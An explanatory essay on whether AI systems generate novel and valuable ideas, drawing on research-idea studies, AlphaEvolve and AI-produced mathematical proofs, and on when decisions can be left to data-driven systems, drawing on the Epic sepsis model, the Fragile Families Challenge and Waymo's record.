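AI systems can produce new and good ideas in mathematics, sometimes on problems that people had failed to solve for generations. In November 2026, specialists certified a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, posed in 1859, that a mathematician at Anthropic had produced with Claude. A computer can check such a proof line by line. The evidence is weaker for ideas that nobody can check quickly, and the best of it concerns older models.

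### What counts as creative?

The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), defined a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable. Novelty alone is easy, since a random string of words is almost certainly new and almost certainly worthless. Boden also separated ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. She described three kinds of creativity:

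- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when physicists compared an atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new within existing rules, as when a composer writes another fugue.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. Chemists assumed that carbon atoms formed open chains until August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that benzene was a ring.

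The classic doubt about machine originality comes from Ada Lovelace's 1843 notes on Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. She wrote that the machine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing answered Ada Lovelace's objection that machines cannot originate anything. He wrote that machines often surprised him, because someone can know a program's rules without knowing everything that follows from them. He also doubted that people meet Lovelace's standard, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from what they were taught.

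Turing's reply addresses whether machines can produce something new, but not whether it would be good. For example, MYCIN's programmers never planned its prescription for cholera, but a patient given it would probably have died. Lovelace's premise is also weaker for data-driven systems, because their developers don't specify the individual steps. Experiments are needed to determine whether their results are good.

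### Research ideas on paper

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) was the first large comparison of research ideas from human experts and a language model. Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the field that studies how computers handle text. Some wrote new ideas, and others rated both these and the model's ideas without knowing which were which.

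The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, worked inside a program that looked up related papers and generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic. The program removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts', by a margin that chance would not easily explain, and slightly less feasible. But the researchers acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and they proposed carrying out the ideas.

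### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, did so. They assigned ideas at random to 43 expert researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours on one and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, changed between the two stages:

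| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas fell from 6.0 to 4.1 for effectiveness, while the human ideas stayed at about 4.8. The final difference was not statistically significant, so the follow-up doesn't establish that the human ideas were better. But the AI ideas lost the lead they had as written proposals.

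The main reason seems to be that reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether it will work, while reviewers of a finished project can look at the experiments. How the program selected ideas may also have contributed. It kept the few that looked best out of thousands, which could favor ideas whose faults are hard to see on paper. The human experts did not choose from so many candidates.

The drop resembles brittleness, since the ideas did well under one kind of assessment and badly under a more realistic one. But the study covers a single field and a model from 2024, so we can't infer from it how well current models' ideas would do.

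### Do models keep having the same ideas?

In the 2024 study, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct and the rest were near-duplicates, according to an automatic measure of similarity.

Jiang and colleagues' *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that this sameness exists between models as well as within each one. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the responses fell into a large cluster around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". If this is typical, a person who asks several models for ideas gets less variety than expected, and so does a group of people who each ask a different model.

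Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalyzed the results and did not find the two clusters. They also objected that *Artificial Hivemind* uses answers to unrelated questions as its baseline, even though any two answers to the same question have something in common. Suppose that similarity averages 0.8 among models' answers to one question, 0.6 among answers that merely share a question, and 0.1 among answers to unrelated questions. The models would then exceed the same-question baseline by 0.2 and the unrelated-question baseline by 0.7.

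Schaeffer and colleagues still found some excess similarity after applying a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their criticism is mostly about the size of the effect. Repetition within one model is better supported, because Si and colleagues also found it when they tried to collect different ideas.

### How preference training can narrow output

Part of the cause is probably the training that makes models pleasant to use. People compare pairs of answers, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the model is then trained to earn a high reward from that program. A penalty, whose strength is β, keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. The best possible result of this training is

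new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better, which they call typicality bias. Suppose this adds α × ln(old probability) to the reward. Then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(rest of the reward / β)

The exponent is greater than 1, so the most likely answers become even more likely. For example, suppose three equally good jokes had old probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 3, and the new probabilities are 78%, 17% and 5%. The model now tells the first joke much more often, although it is no better than the other two.

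Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability, instead of one joke. Software then picks from the list according to those probabilities. A model that favors typical replies will answer a request for one joke with the most typical joke, but it will answer a request for a range with a varied list. Zhang and colleagues found that this method recovered about two-thirds of the variety a model had before preference training, so much of that variety was still in the model but ordinary prompts did not bring it out.

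Asking a model to state probabilities for its answers may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did no better than asking for many answers at once. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the range when asked only for answers and 87.2% when it also had to state probabilities.

### Generating many candidates and checking them

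Variety is useful when something can pick out the good ideas. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a good idea, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and 5,000 have a 99% chance. Repetition reduces these odds, because a copy of a failed idea will also fail. *PRISM* (2026), a proposal for making models' output more varied, notes that repetition makes rare but better answers harder to find.

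The checker has to be very accurate when good ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is good, and the checker accepts every good idea but also 1% of the bad ones. It will accept about ten bad ideas for every good one, so a person who trusts it will usually be wrong.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies this method to computer programs. One of its problems was the kissing number, the largest number of equal balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The answer is 12 in ordinary space, but nobody knows it for 11 dimensions, where the best known arrangement had 592 balls. Combining the accounts in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system works as follows:

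1. A person describes the problem, writes a simple first program and supplies an evaluator, which is code that scores any result. For the kissing number, the evaluator can calculate the distance between every pair of balls, reject any overlap and count the balls.
2. AlphaEvolve selects some of the better programs from its database and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model rewrites part of a program.
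4. The system runs the new program, and the evaluator scores the result.
5. High-scoring programs enter the database. To avoid filling it with copies of one idea, the system can let separate groups of programs develop apart, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.
6. The cycle starts again from step 2.

AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 balls. The improvement is small, but it is certain because anyone can check the distances. The arrangement doesn't prove that 594 is impossible.

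The language model can be wrong most of the time without harming the result, because the evaluator discards its failed attempts. The method doesn't depend on one company's model. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system of the same kind, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

People still structure much of the task, as they did for the customer-service tasks in the first section. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months refining their requests to AlphaEvolve because they discovered hidden constraints only when they saw its results.

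### Open problems on a fixed budget

A company that announces a discovery usually chooses which successes to publish. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, introduced a test that also counts failures. The test uses conjectures from the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68 problems that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The systems had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős problems, chose the 68 from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a leading journal.

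GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), which is remarkable because no person had solved either one. The low score isn't evidence of brittleness, since these problems are far harder than the ones Astra does well on.

OpenAI had reported a more favorable result the month before. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents ten new results from an internal version of Astra, which took about $2,000 of computation in total to find. That is about $200 per result, less than Epoch allowed per problem, so budget alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Epoch's problems may be harder, and OpenAI's list contains only successes.

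### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable claim for about 9% of them. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says an average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

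Mathematicians have verified only part of the collection. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others used. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious.

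Correct results can also be of little interest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and thought seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). But the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that one manuscript, on a special case of the Hodge conjecture, had simplified his work. He added that he didn't know whether anybody understood the proof. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) described it in late November as still unchecked.

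### The most famous problems

AI systems have also produced claims about several of the best-known problems in mathematics. These have reached very different stages of verification.

| Problem | Announced | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | May | Independent mathematicians checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations | September | Lean proof exists but differs from the written paper |
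| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | October | Lean proof exists, but its importance is disputed |
| Riemann Hypothesis | November | Lean experts certified the proof, but no readable version exists |

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that this number grows only very slightly faster than n. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by finding arrangements with about n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Nine mathematicians wrote a companion paper on the proof.

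OpenAI says it has proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", or stop behaving smoothly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* explains that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the computer-checkable Lean proof doesn't match the paper. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

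The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several independent programs checked the proof. This is strong evidence that the theorem is true, though nobody has published an explanation of why it is true.

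### Whose idea was it?

It is hard to rule out that a model got an idea from somebody else, rather than discovering it, when people work with the model or when others are close to the same result.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result led to a dispute of this kind. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. A Lean proof can't resolve the dispute, because it shows that a result is true but doesn't record where the ideas came from.

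The division of labor is clearer in the Riemann proof, though only by Alpöge's account. He says he guided Claude toward the right approach and that Claude overtook him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes one idea he credits to Claude, a choice of length for a chain of mathematical operations called theta lifts.

It is also unclear who posed some of the questions in OpenAI's October release. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at the company would have thought of them, because they were so specialized or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had come up with them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the model did pose them, that would be an important result, because choosing a worthwhile problem is a more open-ended task than solving one.

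### Does success depend on a reliable checker?

Whether AI systems can produce ideas that are both new and good depends largely on how easily the ideas can be checked. The strongest results are in mathematics, where a program can reject a wrong proof. In the research-idea experiments, the only dependable check took 100 hours of an expert's time, and the AI ideas lost their lead after it.

A good checker isn't enough, though, because the model still has to produce something worth checking. Every system in FrontierMath Erdős worked with Lean, and GPT-6 Astra still solved only 2 of the 68 problems. Lean also isn't necessary, since people verified the unit-distance proof. But people are slow, and models can give them an enormous amount to read. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes a trial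 in which AI models solved about eight research problems and also produced thousands of pages of "garbage". Some of the mistakes were deep inside long calculations, where readers could easily miss them.

A proof checker also can't be used to determine whether a theorem is the one people wanted. OpenAI said it had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a foundation of particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics, and described this as part of a Millennium Prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University points out that the official problem statement excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Woit is a fierce critic of the announcement, but his objection would hold even if every line of the Lean proof were correct.

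Language-model judges are unlikely to fill this gap soon. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI reviews of papers focused on technical validity and gave less attention to novelty than experts' reviews did.

### Is any of it transformational?

AlphaEvolve's discoveries are exploratory in Boden's sense, because the system searches for better answers by a standard that the evaluator fixes. It could find a 593rd ball for the kissing number problem, but it had no way to decide that the kissing number is the wrong thing to study.

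The larger mathematical results are harder to classify. The unit-distance proof overturned a conjecture that had stood since 1946, and OpenAI claims to have disproved a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. But a result can overturn a belief without changing the rules. Mathematicians already understood what it would mean for the conjecture to be false, whereas chemists had not been considering a ring of carbon atoms.

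Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built. On that view, the proof would be combinational or exploratory creativity of a very high order. Woit similarly wrote in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that OpenAI's full Yang–Mills manuscript contains few of the new ideas he thinks particle theory needs.

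So there is no clear case of transformational creativity by an AI system yet. This judgment is provisional, partly because people usually recognize a transformation only once others start using the new idea, as chemists did with Kekulé's ring. Mathematicians can't yet use the Riemann proof in this way. Alpöge thinks much of its code may prove unnecessary, according to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. A shorter version could reveal either a clever use of known methods or a new method.

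## When can decisions be left to a system that works only from recorded facts?

A system can usually make a decision on its own when conditions are stable, the records contain the facts that matter, and somebody can notice and undo its mistakes. In such cases, a simple formula often does at least as well as an expert. The danger comes from situations that nobody anticipated. A proof checker can reject a wrong proof before anyone relies on it, but a driverless taxi that stops in front of an ambulance has already caused harm by the time anyone can step in.

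### Choosing the best expected result

In the standard model of decision, you list the states the world might be in, give each one a probability, and choose the action with the highest expected value:

expected value of an action = sum over all states of (probability of the state × value of the action in that state)

Suppose a program advises a farmer whether to plant maize or sorghum. It considers two states and these profits, in thousands of dollars:

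| Crop | Normal year (80%) | Dry year (20%) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | 100 | 40 | 88 |
| Sorghum | 80 | 70 | 78 |

The program recommends maize. Then an insect new to the region destroys maize but barely touches sorghum, so maize loses 50 and sorghum earns 75. The program had left the insect off its list, which amounts to giving it a probability of zero. If it had given the insect a probability above 7.4%, it would have recommended sorghum.

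If the true state is missing from a program's list, the program gives it zero probability, and more evidence can't correct this. By Bayes' rule, a state's new probability is proportional to its old one, so zero stays zero. Suppose a farmer's program considers only dry and normal years, and the crop's leaves turn yellow for some other reason. Leaves turn yellow in 90% of dry years and 10% of normal ones, so the program raises its probability of a dry year from 20% to 69%. It recommends irrigation based on a wrong explanation, in which it is now more confident.

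The farmer could add a state called "something else" and give it 5%, but nobody can say what maize would earn in it.

Most learned systems don't have an explicit list of states, but their inputs limit them in a similar way, because a system can't respond to a fact that no data field or sensor captures.

### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they can't. One of his examples of risk was bursting champagne bottles. A producer doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly what proportion will, and can treat the loss as a regular cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to build a larger factory faces uncertainty, because there are no records of enough similar cases. A farmer who has never thought of the insect that could damage his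 crop is worse off than the manufacturer.

Leonard Savage gave the standard model its best-known mathematical defense in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), but he thought it suited only what he called small worlds. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states, good and rotten, are enough for that decision. Savage thought it would be absurd to plan a whole life this way, and admitted he couldn't fully explain how to choose a small world that leaves out nothing important.

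### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a fact outside the model in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula based on facts such as a professor's age and academic subject gives a 90% probability that he will go to the movies tonight. Then his doctor says he has just broken his leg. A sensible person would drop the prediction, even if the formula is right about professors in general. The formula has no input for broken legs, and its data would have included too few of them to estimate their effect.

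Meehl mostly argued for formulas, though. A broken leg is a good reason to overrule one because it is easy to verify and its effect is nearly certain. He warned that experts also overrule formulas for much weaker reasons.

Overruling a yes-or-no formula helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases people overrule. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 predictions and gets 800 right. In ten of the cases it got wrong, somebody had a broken leg. If people overrule the formula only in those ten, the number of correct predictions rises to 810. If they also overrule it in 100 other cases, 75 of which it had right, they correct 25 mistakes and create 75, so the total falls to 760.

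### Formulas against experts

Formulas usually predict at least as well as experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared the two, mostly in medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two did about equally well. More experienced experts didn't close the gap. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, even though one might expect an interview to reveal facts the formula lacks, such as a broken leg.

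One reason formulas can outperform experts is that people are inconsistent. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinical psychologists to imitate how that psychologist weighed test scores. Most of the formulas diagnosed patients more accurately than the psychologists they imitated. The formulas had no extra information, so the improvement must have come from applying the same weights every time.

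These comparisons favor formulas in one respect. Researchers usually test a formula on cases from the same source as those used to build it, where unlisted events are rare. The results are therefore good evidence about ordinary cases but weak evidence about what happens after a sudden change.

### Do people know when to overrule a formula?

People making a decision often don't know anything useful beyond the recorded facts. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that had started using a test to recommend applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers could ignore the recommendations, but those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If they had made the exceptions because of useful information missing from the test, their hires should have stayed longer.

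Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a computed risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some of the displayed scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were more likely to overrule a recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They could judge whether a score made sense because they had other information about the family, such as the caller's account.

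A person is therefore most useful as a check when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The managers presumably had such information from meeting the applicants, but it seems to have misled them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for medical records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

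In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. They measured its AUROC, which is how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The model scored 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own information, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. At the alert threshold the researchers studied, the model flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

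Part of the difference came from the definition of sepsis. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but had relied on billing codes, which are an imprecise guide to when a patient became ill.

A bigger problem was that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could learn to flag patients whom doctors already suspected of having one. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss on data from before patients with sepsis had received tests or treatment, which is when a warning would have been most useful.

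Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

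### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, each hospital trains the new version on its own patients, and the model uses a clinical definition of sepsis. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

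In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version was better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When they counted only scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new version still reached 0.80 to 0.90, so its predictions don't depend mainly on the old shortcut.

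Most of the model's alerts are still false alarms, because sepsis is uncommon. Of every 1,000 patients in Michigan, 41 developed sepsis. At a threshold that catches 60% of them, the model flags about 25. It also flags 17% of the other 959 patients, or about 163, so only 13% of the flagged patients have sepsis. The highest figure at any of the four systems was 26%.

The threshold doesn't carry over between hospitals either. A threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases in Michigan, while the equivalent threshold at Emory Healthcare in Georgia was 37. A hospital like Michigan's would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold.

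Two features of the 2026 study probably make the model look more accurate than it is. The study left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system, because those patients became septic within an hour of arriving, before blood count results were available. It also counted a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody suspected sepsis in a patient who had it, the record would show no sepsis, so a correct alert would count as a false alarm and a failure to alert would count as a success.

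The new version is an improvement and is accurate enough to prompt a nurse to look at a patient, but not nearly accurate enough to start treatment automatically, because 74% to 87% of the patients it flagged at that threshold, depending on the health system, didn't have sepsis.

### When the records barely predict the outcome

Life outcomes are harder to predict than sepsis, which at least leaves signs in a patient's record. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) tested such predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They used a survey that had followed 4,242 US families from a child's birth, with 12,942 variables per family up to age nine. They asked 160 teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams could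 use any method, and the organizers scored them on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

The score was

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictions) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

R² is 0 for guessing the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error is √0.8, or 89%, of the error from guessing the average, and a score of 0.05 means it is 97%.

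The best entries were also only slightly better than a simple formula with four inputs, three about the mother at the child's birth and one about how the child or family was doing when the child was nine. The teams' machine-learning methods found little else useful in nearly 13,000 variables.

A larger survey or newer methods might improve the predictions, since 4,242 families are few for so many variables and the methods date from 2017. But some of the error would probably remain. In 2024, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and attributed the poor predictions partly to things the survey had never measured.

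The Challenge didn't include any predictions by social workers, so it isn't evidence that people predict better than the formula. Given the same records, social workers would probably do no better. The Challenge's results are a reason to be cautious about using such predictions to decide what happens to a particular family.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless cars are the largest current test of leaving physical decisions to a data-driven system. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says they were making about 450,000 trips a week in 2025. They operated in places with generally good weather, and people were available to help remotely.

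Waymo publishes a comparison with human drivers in the same areas. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row means that Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 58. The figures count every crash in which another vehicle hit a Waymo, whoever was at fault. Front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48%, perhaps because careful driving can do little to prevent being hit from behind.

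This is the company's own analysis, but outsiders can check it. Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government, it publishes the underlying data, and it has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers. It adjusted the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Those figures cover all human drivers, including drunk ones, so the analysis doesn't establish how Waymo compares with a careful, sober driver in a new car. It also excludes freeways, and the company says it hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

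Even with these limits, a 95% reduction is too large to dismiss. The evidence supports leaving the driving to Waymo's system on ordinary city streets. The cars must also be able to handle many unusual events, because they would have encountered plenty of them over 271 million miles.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut off power to about 30% of San Francisco. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve them by hand at least 63 times. The cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

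*Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large outage. Sometimes, though, a car would ask a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. This had worked in smaller outages, but with so many signals dark at once, the requests formed a backlog and cars waited in the road for an answer.

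A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour, and 20 workers can each answer 60 requests an hour. They can handle 1,200 requests, which is enough. If an outage makes every car ask four times an hour, 4,000 requests arrive, and after one hour 2,800 are still waiting. The next car to ask would wait more than two hours. (The real numbers aren't public. Waymo declined to tell city supervisors how many remote workers it has for each car.)

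The listed states were therefore too narrow for the fleet as a whole. The engineers had allowed for a dark signal, but apparently not for thousands of cars needing help with the same problem at the same time. Fortune (2025) quotes Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, who called the incident an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

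This is partly right, but the cars' software also determines what they do while they wait. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that technical standards should set a minimum for how safe a car's position must be when it gives up driving. A car that pulls over to wait for help causes much less trouble than one that stops in an intersection.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage knocked out cellular networks, so the event that made cars need help could also cut them off from it. An earthquake could do this on a larger scale. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators should require proof that Waymo could cope with an earthquake.

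Waymo's crash record is consistent with all of this, because a taxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it doesn't add to the crash rate. A company can have an excellent crash record and still do badly in an emergency.

Waymo apologized at a city hearing in March 2026. It has since given its cars more information about power cuts and changed how it prioritizes requests.

### Failures that came back after a fix

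Waymo's problems in 2026 were closer to brittleness in the driving itself. In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 taxis because some had failed to recognize closed ramps and construction zones on freeways. The problem returned in November, when three taxis entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from freeways, and the company suspended its freeway service in other states too.

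The cars also had trouble with school buses, which drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. Schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. But The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry a year later because most of the known violations happened after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

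Another fault involved a police officer directing traffic by hand. A Waymo was following the officer's signals when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and the car had a collision. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* says the company finished updating its cars for this on November 6.

In each of these cases, people temporarily changed how cars should drive on a familiar road. A lane is normally safe to drive in, but not when workers have closed it. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and drive into construction zones, and nobody has published how often people or Waymos do so per encounter, so it isn't clear that Waymo's cars are worse at this than people. But when one person misjudges a closed lane, the mistake doesn't spread to other drivers, whereas thousands of Waymos run similar software and could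 make the same mistake.

Despite these failures, Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

### Conditions for leaving a decision to a system

The choice between a system and a person can be written in the terms of the standard model. Let g be the average gain from using the system in an ordinary case. Let q be the share of cases in which something outside the model matters, and L the extra loss when the system handles one of them instead of a person. Using the system is better on average if

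(1 − q) × g > q × L

If the system saves $2 on each ordinary decision and loses an extra $10,000 on each exceptional one, it is worth using only if fewer than about one case in 5,000 is exceptional.

Nobody can know q and L precisely, because they concern events that nobody listed. Five conditions help keep them small, or at least reveal when they are large.

One requirement is that conditions stay stable, because change produces cases unlike those in the records. For example, a hospital that starts admitting more cancer patients should expect to recheck its sepsis model.

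Quick feedback lets people estimate how often the system fails and correct it. A taxi company hears about a crash the same day, but a prediction about a nine-year-old takes six years to check. The feedback also has to cover the harm that matters. Waymo could not have learned from crash statistics that its remote staff couldn't cope with a citywide outage.

Complete records make it less likely that a system will miss a fact that should change its decision. A large dataset can still lack the right facts, as the Fragile Families data did with 12,942 variables. The facts must also be available before the decision, and the antibiotic data in the first sepsis model were not.

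An error does less harm if it can be reversed. A false sepsis alert takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, although after hundreds of them the staff may ignore the next one. A self-driving car that enters a construction zone, however, may hit a worker before anyone can intervene.

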